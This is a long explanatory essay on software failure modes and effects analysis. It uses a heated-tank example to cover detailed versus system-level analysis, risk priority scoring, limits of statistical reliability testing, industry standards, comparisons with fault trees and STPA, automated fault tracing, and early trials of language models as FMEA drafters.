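The worksheet can become wrong later, even if nobody changes the program. If the factory fits a heating element twice as powerful, the liquid rises from 60 to 90 °C in seven and a half minutes, and every judgement about timing needs rechecking. Betancourt and colleagues give an example in which the code itself changed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's software for navigating to Mars was about 30 years old when they wrote, and engineers revised it from time to time as needs changed. Despite the software's age, the number of defects discovered had not fallen over those 30 years.

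For this reason, SAE asks for a new review after each design change to look for new failure modes and confirm that the existing protections still work. ECSS asks for a check at every project milestone. Checking 20 rows takes an afternoon, but checking many more becomes a substantial part of the cost.

### The same tank, variable by variable

A detailed software FMEA applies the same steps to much smaller items. The analyst takes each variable, a named place in memory where the program keeps a value, and assumes that its value is wrong. The analyst then follows the wrong value through every instruction that uses it until it either disappears or changes an output. ECSS, drawing on Goddard, says that this requires a description of the software at least as precise as pseudo-code, a simplified outline of the program's instructions.

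According to SAE, the failure modes of each variable should form a logically complete set for its type. A yes/no variable can be "yes" when it should be "no", or the reverse. A temperature variable can be too high, too low, stuck at one value or outside its permitted range, or it can change at the wrong moment. More complicated data structures have more failure modes, and finding these may require detailed knowledge of how the compiler stores the data.

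If the tank's program has 40 variables with five failure modes each, the analysis of the variables has 200 rows, compared with 20 for the modules. A few of the 200 rows might look like this.

| Variable | Wrong value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | 95 instead of 60 | Control module keeps heating past 90 °C, although the readings are correct and recent |
| Largest change the filter module accepts | 0 degrees instead of 1 | Filter module rejects every reading that differs from the last; stored temperature freezes |
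| Time of the newest reading | Always equal to the current time | Age check never acts |
| Heating command | Stuck at "on" | Element keeps heating |
| Display brightness | Any | No effect on the temperature |

The team already knew from the module rows that the control module might send "on" when it should send "off". The set point row adds that a single wrong number can cause this, and that neither the filter module nor the age check would reveal it. The programmers could store the set point in two places and compare the copies, or reject any value above 70 °C. Betancourt and colleagues mention a case of this kind, the loss of NASA's Mars Global Surveyor, which they attribute to one byte of memory with the wrong value.

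The other rows mostly repeat effects already seen. The tank overheats in the same way whether the temperature value is frozen because of the filter module's limit, its stored readings or one of its counters. The analyst still has to trace each variable to establish this, which is why analysis at the detailed level is so slow.

SAE recommends detailed software FMEA mainly for small embedded systems whose hardware gives little protection to memory and calculations. Some computers have memory that detects and corrects its own errors, and they check data for corruption whenever they move it. If the hardware catches all plausible errors of this sort before the program uses the data, SAE considers a detailed FMEA usually not worth its cost.

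This advice makes sense for values corrupted by electrical noise or a failing chip, but it is less convincing for programming mistakes. If a programmer mistakenly types 95 as the set point, error-correcting memory will still store 95. A team that skips the detailed analysis because it has good hardware still needs another way, such as code review or testing, to find values that the program gets wrong.

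### What the two levels cost

The best-known estimate of the effort also comes from Goddard's 2000 paper, and Betancourt and colleagues repeat it. If the system-level analysis of a program takes six weeks of labour, the detailed analysis will probably take six or seven person-months, or between four and five times as long. This is one expert's rule of thumb, given as an example, with no range for different kinds of program. The tank's detailed analysis has ten times as many rows as its system-level analysis, so the increase in effort would match the estimate if each variable took about half as long to trace as a module's failure.

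By 2010 Goddard had come to doubt the more expensive, detailed analysis, and told the regulators that its value was questionable and that FMEA was more effective at the system level. This doubt deserves a good deal of weight because Goddard had done more than most people to develop the detailed analysis and had reported good results from using both levels.

European space guidance has also moved away from analysing source code. ECSS (2012) envisaged such analysis "in extreme cases". The 2017 edition lists the removal of that discussion among its changes, although one passage still permits source-code analysis "if necessary".

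Analysts can reduce the work at the detailed level. SAE advises doing this analysis only for functions that the functional analysis has shown to need high safety or high reliability. Betancourt and colleagues report that some specialists begin with a fault tree and then apply FMEA only to its most important basic events. For the tank, the tree would start from "liquid above 90 °C" and work back to the variables that influence the heating command. If there were 12 of these, the analyst would fill in 60 rows instead of 200. Other specialists prefer to begin with the FMEA and draw fault trees for its most serious effects.

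A team that starts from a tree can miss interference, because the tree would omit variables with no designed link to the heating, such as the display's. Omitting them is safe only if the display module cannot write to the control module's memory.

### When in a project each level pays

NASA expects software FMEA to be most beneficial during requirements and design. The analysis is easier later, when the components are known, but by then it is often too late or too expensive to change the design. Early on, analysts must partly guess what the lower-level components will be. NASA considers this guessing useful up to a point, because a wrong guess can reveal a disagreement, but sees no value in analysing a product that is not ready.

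| Stage | What the team can analyse | What it can still change cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Functions, such as "stop heating at 60 °C" | The requirements; whether the tank has an independent cut-out |
| Architecture | Modules and the data they exchange | Time stamps, separation of memory, what the watchdog checks |
| Detailed design and early code | Variables in the critical modules | Range checks, duplicate storage of important values |
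| After delivery | Whatever has changed | Software corrections, operating limits, test intervals |

At the requirements stage, the manufacturer can simply add the cut-out to the parts list. Once it has installed a hundred tanks, it has to send an electrician to each one to fit the device. SAE similarly warns that the analysis adds expense without improving the product if the results arrive after the design has become too costly to change.

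An interface FMEA can begin once the team has defined what the modules will send one another, before anyone has designed their internals. It is most useful when separate groups write the modules. The rule that the time stamp must come from the sensor module is a typical result. Without it, each group could build its part correctly and an old reading could still look new, because nobody had agreed whose clock to use.

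The detailed analysis cannot start until there is at least a precise design, and its value depends on what protection the machine has. If the tank has an independent cut-out that the staff test regularly, no single wrong variable in its program can take the liquid past 90 °C. Most of the 200 rows would list a cold tank or a stopped production line as the outcome, so months of tracing variables would be hard to justify on safety grounds. The steering of a moving car is a much better candidate, because the designers cannot protect the driver simply by switching the steering off.

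## Ranking software failures when no failure rate is known

The detailed analysis of the tank has 200 rows, and the team needs to decide which to deal with first. The team can usually judge how bad a software failure would be, but it doesn't know the failure rate that the most familiar scoring method requires.

### The risk priority number

Many companies rank the failure modes in an FMEA by risk priority number. The team scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it expects the cause to arise) and detection. A high detection score means that the existing tests and checks would probably miss the problem. The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number and starts with the failure mode that has the highest.

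Suppose the team scores two failures of the tank before anyone has fitted the thermal cut-out.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter module frozen at 58 °C; fumes could kill someone | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Display goes blank; operator has to restart it | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |

The frozen reading gets a 1 for occurrence because the code "has been tested" and nobody has seen the reading freeze, and a 2 for detection because the team believes the tests would have caught it. The blank display gets a realistic 5 for occurrence because it has happened several times. As a result, the blank display, which is a nuisance, gets a risk priority number four times as high as that of the frozen reading, which could kill someone. If the company acts only on numbers above 50, nobody will look at the frozen reading again.

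The occurrence score of 1 repeats the old assumption that the software works. The analysts gave the failure a row, but scoring it 1 has much the same effect as leaving it out. The team also counted its tests twice, once under occurrence and once under detection. The order of the two failures depends entirely on the frozen reading's occurrence score, which has the least evidence behind it. If that score were 4, the failures would tie at 80, and if it were 5, the frozen reading would lead with 100.

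Multiplying the scores is questionable for hardware too, because they are only ranks. A trivial failure that happens constantly and that the tests always catch scores 2 × 10 × 1, which is also 20.

### How long a test would have to run

The team might try to defend the 1 with hours of testing. Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt), and if the true rate is higher than λ, the chance is smaller still. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below λ, the team has to test until a clean record would have a probability of only 1 − C at that rate. This gives

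t = −ln(1 − C)/λ.

For 95% confidence, the test has to last about three times as long as the average interval between failures that the team wants to claim, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiple, and 4.6 for 99% confidence.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence | Time on one machine |
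|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Below 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The first row is the rate AECL assigned to every software event in its second analysis of the Therac-25. The third is the rate NASA's draft FMEA standard gives for a likelihood score of 6, which is not a low score. The last is a common target in civil aviation for failures that could destroy an aircraft.

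Testing many copies at once shortens the test. A hundred controllers would complete 30,000 hours in less than two weeks, but even 10,000 controllers would need 34 years to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If one of them fails, the programmers correct the fault, and strictly speaking the count starts again because the program has changed.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument well known. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. If the system just met that target, one copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

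Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an engineer starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only about 50%. After a year without a failure, the tank's controller would have about a 50% chance of running another year without one, and about a 9% chance of running another ten. An engineer who starts out confident in the program gets a higher figure, but it comes mostly from that initial confidence, which needs its own evidence.

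### Attempts to shorten the test

Reliability growth models use the history of corrections. As programmers remove faults, the remaining ones tend to show up less often, and the models extend this trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the trend would reach their aviation target after 23 corrections, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

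Faster testing works better, but only for programs that run rarely. If a machine uses a program once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's average test time falls to 16 days. Testing at that speed saves no time for a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second, because the program already handles inputs that fast in flight. Someone also has to work out the correct output for every test, which can take longer than running it.

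A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority produce. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. That calculation is wrong if the versions share mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People given the same problem had evidently made mistakes in the same places, even though their versions differed, unlike the identical code in the heater's two controllers.

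Testing can easily miss such shared mistakes. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so the team might conclude that the versions fail independently and claim a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

### Whether a program can have a failure probability

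Some engineers object to the whole calculation because software failures are systematic, which seems to leave no place for a probability.

Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But its inputs come unpredictably from the outside world, so its failures are unpredictable too. In Ladkin and Littlewood's more exact account, a program handles each possible input either correctly or incorrectly, and its probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs it handles incorrectly.

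In the domestic water heater example, the original program overheats the water if it misses the reading of 60. If interference wipes out one reading in 10,000, roughly one heating cycle in 10,000 will go wrong. At three cycles a day, a household would see a failure about once every nine years, while a manufacturer with 10,000 heaters in use would have about three failures a day. In a workshop where a welding machine wipes out one reading in 100, the same code would fail about once a month.

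This seems to me a complete answer to the objection in principle. 

It also means that a program's failure rate applies only to a particular setting, so a rate measured in the house would be badly wrong for the workshop.

The test-time formula therefore holds only under strict conditions. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists the main ones:

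- The inputs in the test must follow the same distribution as those in future use.
- The chance of failure must stay constant and must not depend on what the program did earlier.
- Somebody must notice and record every failure, including any that another failure hides.
- Nothing unrecorded in the surroundings may affect the result.

A bench test of the tank's controller could easily break two of these. If the test rig never interrupts the readings, the filter module will never freeze, however long the test runs. If it does interrupt them, the stored 58 °C will still look normal unless someone measures the liquid with a separate thermometer.

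The last condition can fail unexpectedly. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Programs with a memory are harder to test in this way. Ladkin considers a customer who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The logs are long enough for the formula, but an operating system's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started up. The whole sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown therefore counts as a single input, which will almost never occur twice. Ladkin sees no practical way to show that future use will match past use.

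### Rules that leave probability out

Several industries rank software failures without using a probability. Makers of medical devices follow IEC 62304, whose 2006 text required them to assume a 100% probability of software failure if the failure could cause a hazard. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* advises judging most software risks by the severity of the harm alone.

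The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, objects that assuming 100% is unworkable when the program is the whole product. If the analysis assumes that a program for displaying drug doses always shows the wrong dose, the risk will almost never be acceptable. The 2015 amendment narrowed the rule. Manufacturers still assume a probability of 100% when they assign the software to a safety class, which determines how rigorously they must develop it, but they may use other estimates elsewhere in the risk analysis. They can also move the software to a lower class if protection outside it, such as an independent cut-out, reduces the risk.

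The 2015 text is still current. A second edition remained a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), and the Johner Institute thinks it may not appear until 2029.

The US military combines severity with how much control the software has over the hardware. *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* (Whitford, 2015) describes the resulting index, in which 1 requires the most work.

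| What the software can do | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act with no chance for anything to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Act, but an independent mechanism has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Give a command that something else must complete | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Inform an operator who decides | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An index of 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. An index of 2 requires all of these except the code analysis, and an index of 4 requires only the testing. If a project skips a task required at index 1, it has to record the software's contribution to the risk as high. Missing evidence therefore counts against the software, whereas a lack of observed failures lowered its risk priority number.

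The tank's software starts in the top row, and its index is 1 because the fumes could kill someone. The thermal cut-out moves it to the second row, where the index for a catastrophic outcome is still 1. The military rule is therefore stricter than the argument that a well-tested cut-out makes a detailed analysis of the code hard to justify. It protects against a cut-out that turns out not to work, but it requires considerable effort for a tank with four modules.

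European space projects normally rank hardware failures by combining severity with a probability score. ECSS advised in 2012 against giving software failure modes a probability score, because the assumptions behind software reliability models do not hold for most custom-written programs. Analysts instead put each failure mode in a category from A to D according to its effect on the system, and a component takes the category of its worst failure mode. For categories A and B, tests must execute every statement and every outcome of every decision.

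The *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2019), from the American and German car industry associations, replaces the risk priority number with a table that turns the three scores into a high, medium or low priority for action, giving most weight to severity. The frozen reading (scores of 10, 4 and 2) and the blank display (4, 5 and 4) both have a risk priority number of 80, but the table gives the frozen reading a high priority and the blank display a low one.

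But the table still depends on the occurrence score. If the team gives the frozen reading its original 1, or even a 2 or a 3, the priority is low. The handbook reserves the 1 for causes that the design has eliminated, so a team should not assign it just because the software has passed some tests. A team that has to use the table for software could enter 10 for occurrence wherever it has no evidence of a rate, which would give every potentially lethal failure a high priority.

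Ranking by severity puts too many failures at the top. Whitford notes that software failures in weapon and combat systems most often count as catastrophic. In the tank example, four of the six sample rows can end with the liquid above 90 °C, so severity cannot separate them. The team could start with the rows where the compensating provisions column is empty, since it can check that column against the design without knowing how often the software fails.

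### Where a number is still useful

A failure probability is easiest to support for a protection system that acts only on demand and returns to the same starting state each time. Suppose the tank's manufacturer built a separate computerised cut-out and wanted to show that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The formula works for demands as well as hours, so the manufacturer would need about 30,000 simulated overheatings without a failure, which would take about three weeks at one a minute. The simulations would have to resemble real cases, including the half-full tanks and interrupted readings.

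The Johner Institute suggests that careful development and thorough testing should justify claiming that software has a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 per use. Running the software 300 times under representative conditions without a failure would support this figure at 95% confidence. But the institute relies partly on tests that run nearly all of the code, and running every line once does not show how the program behaves across the range of inputs it will receive.

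Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Such figures can still affect decisions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that British projects need them to show that they have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Ashmore accepts that quantifying reliability will not be practical for every program, but warns that where it is practical, a team that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

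Nuclear regulators also want a failure rate because their risk models add up the probabilities of the different ways an accident could happen, and a protection system with no figure for its software looks safer than it is. NRC's *Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods for Digital Systems* (2008) found no consensus on how to quantify the reliability of digital systems. This had held back the use of risk models in decisions about those systems. The researchers modelled a digital system that controls the water supply to a plant's steam generators and described where software failure rates would fit in the model, but estimating the risk from software faults was largely outside the project's scope.

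## What software FMEA has found, by hand and by machine

Most of the published evidence on software FMEA comes from experience reports, in which engineers describe what they found when they tried the method on a project. A few studies compare it with other methods on the same system, and researchers have built tools that automate some of the tracing. Some of the findings were clearly useful, but almost nobody has measured how many problems the analysts missed.

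### Spacecraft requirements

In the mid-1990s, analysts on two projects used software FMEA to examine the requirements for critical spacecraft software, then did a backward search similar to fault tree analysis. The FMEA found some ambiguous, inconsistent and missing requirements. Together, the two methods found four significant unresolved problems, which involved complicated interfaces and dependencies that nobody had anticipated.

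These problems were worth finding because faulty requirements and misunderstood interfaces were also the most common sources of safety-related errors in the Voyager and Galileo software.

The analysts used both searches to find the four problems, so the findings cannot be credited to FMEA alone. Tracing the tank's frozen reading to the noise filter also took a backward step. No second team worked without FMEA for comparison, so an ordinary review might have found the same four problems.

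### A family of cockpit displays

In 1998, Lutz, Helmer and colleagues used the same pair of searches on software for cockpit displays (*Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*). The displays show pilots the aircraft's orientation, the autopilot's status and any failures. A project was developing reusable software for a family of these displays, and the analysts examined two components as they existed on three different aircraft. An error in the displays could contribute to a catastrophe, so the software might have to meet the strictest level of DO-178B.

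The analysts filled in one set of FMEA tables for data and another for events. One row covered the step that removes the words "AP Engaged" when the autopilot disengages. If the processing stops before that step, the words stay on the screen, and the pilot may think the autopilot is still flying the aircraft.

The FMEA produced nine possible hazardous situations, and the analysts drew fault trees for the three that worried them most:

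- The autopilot is engaged but the display shows that it is not.
- A fault warning appears when there is no fault.
- A guidance cue stays on the screen when the software should have removed it.

The third tree branched into four failures that the software might not detect, such as an unusual attitude of the aircraft. The analysts used the trees to derive new requirements for the project to consider. For example, the software should ignore very brief failures and should not show contradictory symbols together.

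They also found a quick way to get the results reviewed. They wrote each hazard as a question and an answer, such as "what if data arrive faster than the software can process them?" and "handled by ignoring the excess". An expert on the displays could then confirm or correct the answer. Where the existing response was weak, the answer became a draft requirement.

The best-known number from this work, 34 issues, came from modelling the requirements and going through a safety checklist, not from the FMEA. Eleven of the issues led to updated documents, nine were still open, eight had answers in other documents, and six were the analysts' own mistakes. The last two groups, 14 of the 34 issues or about 40%, apparently needed no change to the requirements. Figures for false alarms are rare in this kind of work, and there is no similar breakdown for the nine hazardous situations from the FMEA.

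Lutz and colleagues found no design or coding errors in the existing aircraft, which is unsurprising because they were examining requirements for a future product and the existing displays were already flying. Their results support using FMEA to improve a specification but are not evidence that it finds faults in finished code.

### A defect that proof and testing had missed

A more impressive example of fault-finding comes from South Korea, though it used a fault tree rather than FMEA. Betancourt and colleagues report that the Korean Atomic Energy Research Institute applied a fault tree technique designed for software to one small, critical module of a reactor protection system. The analysis revealed a defect that had been missed by both testing and formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program has certain specified properties.

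Proofs and tests cover only the properties and inputs that somebody thought to check, so working back from a dangerous output can raise a question that nobody had written down. But Betancourt and colleagues suggest that the real weakness was that the earlier checks were poorly specified. If so, better specifications might have exposed the defect without a third technique.

In an FMEA of the same module, the analyst could have completed the row for a wrong output without looking for the defect. Betancourt and colleagues found no report of FMEA succeeding in assuring finished software. The benefits they found in the literature came during development, as with the spacecraft and the cockpit displays.

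### FMEA, fault trees and STPA in a controlled experiment

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared FMEA and fault trees with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a newer method for finding unsafe control actions, whether or not a part has failed. They knew of no earlier controlled experiment on all three.

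Their participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Across the groups, every method was paired with every system once. Before each task, the group had two hours of training in the method, then up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

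| Average per task | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was significantly more effective than FMEA (p = 0.021), and FMEA was significantly more effective than fault trees (p = 0.044). STPA also took significantly longer than the other two, but the difference in time between FMEA and fault trees could easily have been due to chance.

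The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The paper's abstract also reports no significant difference in applicability, meaning how well the students thought they could apply each method to software, but the detailed results show that they rated STPA significantly higher than FMEA (p = 0.003). They gave FMEA top marks for being easy to learn, yet they most often answered "disagree" when asked whether its tables made it easy to document software requirements.

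In the first row of the table, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner give each method's share of all the requirements that the three methods produced, and the three averages add up to exactly 100%. They call this share recall, which usually means the share of existing problems that were found, but here it only compares the lengths of the three lists. It doesn't measure how much all three methods missed, and it counts a trivial requirement as much as a vital one.

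STPA's advantage was also smaller per minute of work. The STPA lists were about 36% longer than the FMEA lists but took about 23% longer to produce, so STPA yielded only about 10% more requirements per minute. The version of FMEA in the experiment included calculating risk priority numbers, which takes time and adds no requirements.

The small amount of data is a bigger limitation. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so the comparison of effectiveness uses only nine lists, three for each method. One unusually productive session could have changed the result. The participants also had little experience of safety analysis, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that professionals might perform differently.

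They also cite a 2014 study in which Leveson, who developed STPA, and several colleagues compared it with the standard civil aviation process, which includes FMEA, on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards involving software, people and operations that the standard process had omitted. The result is useful, but Leveson is likely to be unusually good at using a method she invented.

### Two analysts and one collision avoidance system

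In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues found much less difference between the two methods. They analysed a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already applied STPA to it. Beer, who had 20 years of industry experience, carried out the FMEA from the same documents without reading the STPA results. The two analyses took roughly the same time, although nobody measured it precisely.

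The FMEA listed 21 failures and the STPA listed 22 hazards. The published diagram shows 13 in common, nine found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA. In the detailed table, however, two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries, so the 13 common FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA hazards, and the FMEA missed the other 11. By the table, the two methods therefore found 30 separate hazards between them, of which STPA found 22 and FMEA found 19.

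Each analysis therefore missed a lot. The STPA left out a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk priority number in the FMEA's table, and the FMEA left out unnecessary braking, which the STPA included.

The second omission is surprising, because unwanted braking is a case of unwanted output. Beer's worksheet mostly had one failure mode for each function, usually that it failed or calculated something wrongly. An analyst who applied all five basic modes to the brake controller would probably have thought of unwanted braking. STPA has similar prompts built in, such as a command that is missing, unsafe, too late or stopped too soon. Sulaman and colleagues credit these prompts with making the STPA list of causes more detailed, especially for communication errors. Using FMEA with a good list of failure modes may therefore provide some of STPA's advantage.

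Software was involved in similar shares of the hazards, about 16 of the 22 from STPA and 13 of the 19 from FMEA. This is evidence that FMEA can find more than hardware failures. But each method had one analyst, so nobody can separate the method's effect from the analyst's. Sulaman also made the first comparison of the two lists, and Beer added one more match when reviewing it.

The worksheet contains another misleading risk priority number. An attack that impersonates one of the car's measuring devices received the maximum severity score of 5 but an occurrence score of 1. Its risk priority number of 15 was the lowest in the table.

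### Tracing effects through the code automatically

In *Can Software Benefit from Product based Evidence of Reliability?*, Neal Snooke calls software FMEA by hand "extremely tedious and expensive" and argues that it will be practical only when a computer traces the faults. Goddard's estimate of six or seven person-months for a detailed analysis supports the complaint. Snooke proposes following hypothetical faults through the program without running it.

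On the tank's program, such a tool would work roughly as follows:

1. It reads the code and records which values each value depends on. The heating command depends on the stored temperature and the set point, for example.
2. It marks one value as faulty, such as the stored temperature.
3. It marks everything that depends on that value as possibly faulty, then everything that depends on those values, and so on.
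4. It lists the outputs it has reached and the functions they serve, such as "stop heating at 60 °C".

The third step has to include decisions as well as calculations, because if a faulty value determines whether an instruction runs, whatever that instruction changes may be wrong too. The tool then repeats the process for each of the 40 variables. It would show that a wrong set point can reach the relay but a wrong display brightness can't, which is most of what an analyst wants to know from the 200 rows.

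Snooke treats each value as normal, faulty or possibly faulty, so the tool does not need actual temperatures. It assumes the worst case. If one entry in a list is wrong, the tool predicts that the error can reach any code that uses the list. The analysis covers all inputs, but its results are less precise than those of a test, which covers only one set.

A tool that tracks only whether a value is faulty, and not the value itself, can raise false alarms. Suppose the filter module rejects every reading above 200 °C. A reading of 300 °C could never reach the control module, but the tool would still report a path to the heater. Snooke suggests that the engineer write down why the failure cannot happen and add a check to the code that enforces this. That would be good practice in a small program, but a large one might produce thousands of such reports.

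The method also depends on knowing every route by which one value can affect another. Snooke warns that in software "any fault can lead to almost any effect", and relies on modern programming languages and good design to limit the routes. Code that does not create new data structures while running is much easier to analyse, and many embedded controllers are written that way. But if the tank's display module can write outside its own memory, a simple graph will contain no arrow from the display to the set point, so the tool would miss interference that a human analyst might also overlook.

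Snooke and a colleague had investigated automated software FMEA in 2008, and similar techniques had worked well for electrical circuits. The 2010 paper argues for the approach but does not measure how much time it would save or how many dangerous effects it would find.

### Injecting faults into a simulated e-bike

Another way to automate the tracing is to run a model of the whole machine with a fault in it. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, tried this on an electric bicycle. They used Simulink, a program for building working models from connected blocks, and its add-on Simulink Fault Analyzer.

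The model included the battery, the motor, the sensors and the software that controls the motor's speed. To inject a fault, the engineer selects a signal between two blocks and chooses how to alter it. The add-on can hold the signal constant, delay it, reverse it or add noise, among other things. The engineer also decides when the fault begins, for example when the motor passes 50 revolutions per minute. The computer then runs the model with and without the fault so the engineer can compare the results.

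The tank's frozen temperature reading would be an easy case. The engineer would hold the filter module's output at 58 °C and watch the simulated liquid pass 90 °C after sixteen minutes.

For the e-bike, the researchers listed 15 possible faults, and the controller's designer rated how plausible, frequent and serious each one was. They dropped two that scored low on all three. Of the remaining 13, eight affected sensors and five the control software. The designer predicted the effect of each fault before seeing the simulation. Eight of the predictions were right and five were at least partly wrong.

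| Injected fault | What the designer expected | What the simulation showed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the sensor for the motor's position | Very high currents; motor stops | Simulation crashed because the model could not handle a position of 0 |
| Position sensor stuck at one value | Very high currents; motor stops and stays still | High currents, but an oscillating speed and a violent correction when the fault ended |
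| Noise in the controller's output | Large swings in the currents | Slight swings |
| Controller's output too strong | Unnecessary acceleration | Strong oscillations in the output |
| Controller's output stuck at one value | Acceleration until the currents balance or the fault ends | Speed alternates between very high and very low |

The first surprise exposed a real mistake in the model of the inverter, which supplies current to the motor. The position should always be a number from 1 to 6, and the designer had not considered what the inverter should do with any other value. Bombarda and colleagues say it should bring the bike to a gradual stop. Because the mistake was in a model, nobody knows whether a real e-bike would have had it.

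The last surprise, and the most alarming for a rider, was that the bike reached about 40 km/h, well above the European limit of 25 km/h for motor assistance, and then slowed sharply without any command to brake. This result depends partly on how the researchers set up the fault, which switched on and off with the bike's speed and so made the bike repeatedly speed up and slow down. The designer had predicted the acceleration correctly, and a fault that stayed on would have matched the prediction better.

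The controller's designer was wrong, at least in part, about the effects of five of the 13 faults, and an outside analyst would probably do worse. This is still a useful warning for anyone who fills in the effects column from memory. However, the designer also co-wrote the paper, and 13 faults in one model are too few for a reliable error rate.

The trial also required a lot of preparation. Building the e-bike model had taken about 100 hours, and the researchers estimated that they spent six months learning enough about e-bikes to design the faults. An engineer who already knew the machine would need much less time, but someone would still have to decide which faults to inject, because the simulation only works out their effects. Thinking about the faults did help the designer come up with new ones involving the battery and the inverter.

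The add-on could not apply one fault to several signals, so the researchers had to alter the model itself to simulate common-cause failures, such as electrical interference that disturbs several wires at once. Simulation also covers only the situations that somebody runs. If every run starts with a full tank, the results will not show that a half-full tank heats faster.

### Language models as drafters

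Language models can help think of possible failures, a task that simulation leaves to people. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the models speed up writing failure modes, causes and effects, and can suggest failures the team had not considered. But their scores for severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent, and people still need to check the results. The inconsistency is unsurprising for software, since human analysts have no sound basis for scoring occurrence either.

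Researchers have mostly tried using AI for FMEA on industrial equipment. *Chat-of-Thought* (2025) describes several AI agents that take different specialist roles and work together on an FMEA table. *From Documents to Database* (2025) extracts failure modes for industrial equipment from documents. The researchers plan to add existing FMEA databases and perhaps equipment drawings. Pumps and motors are a favourable test because engineers have spent decades writing about how they fail. A newly written filter module has no such literature, so the model has to work from the design.

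The clearest measurement comes from a related task. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) used a language model to write reports explaining faults in aircraft engines, then checked how many of the causal chains in an existing FMEA appeared in the reports. The model covered 34% of the chains without access to the FMEA and 71% with it. Its rate of invented statements also fell by about 20% with access. Most of the invented statements referred to sensor channels that the preceding analysis had not flagged.

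In every version, the reports written without the FMEA agreed with the sensor evidence more than 90% of the time and with the diagnosis more than 94% of the time. A reader checking each statement would have found most of them sound and might not have noticed that two thirds of the causal chains were missing. A report on one fault does not need to mention every chain, so the share of missing chains does not translate directly into a share of missing FMEA rows. Still, a language model seems to benefit from an existing FMEA, which it would not have when writing the first one for a system.

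*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) gives another reason not to judge an FMEA draft by how closely it resembles an expert's writing. The researchers had three language models produce systems engineering documents with three different sets of instructions, collected 52 responses from each of the nine combinations, and compared them with an expert's work. They then closely examined only the set whose text was statistically most like the expert's. Some of those responses came close to the expert's work, but even this set went wrong in three recurring ways.

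Language models have improved greatly since the 2025 trials, so current ones would probably do better. In a good trial for software, several experts would first agree on the correct rows for a real program. Suppose they agree on 100 rows and the model drafts 110, of which 80 match. The draft then lacks 20 of the experts' rows and has 30 extra ones. Some of the extra rows will be invented, but others may be real failures that the experts overlooked, so somebody has to check each one against the design. Published counts of matching, missing and extra rows for software FMEA are very hard to find.

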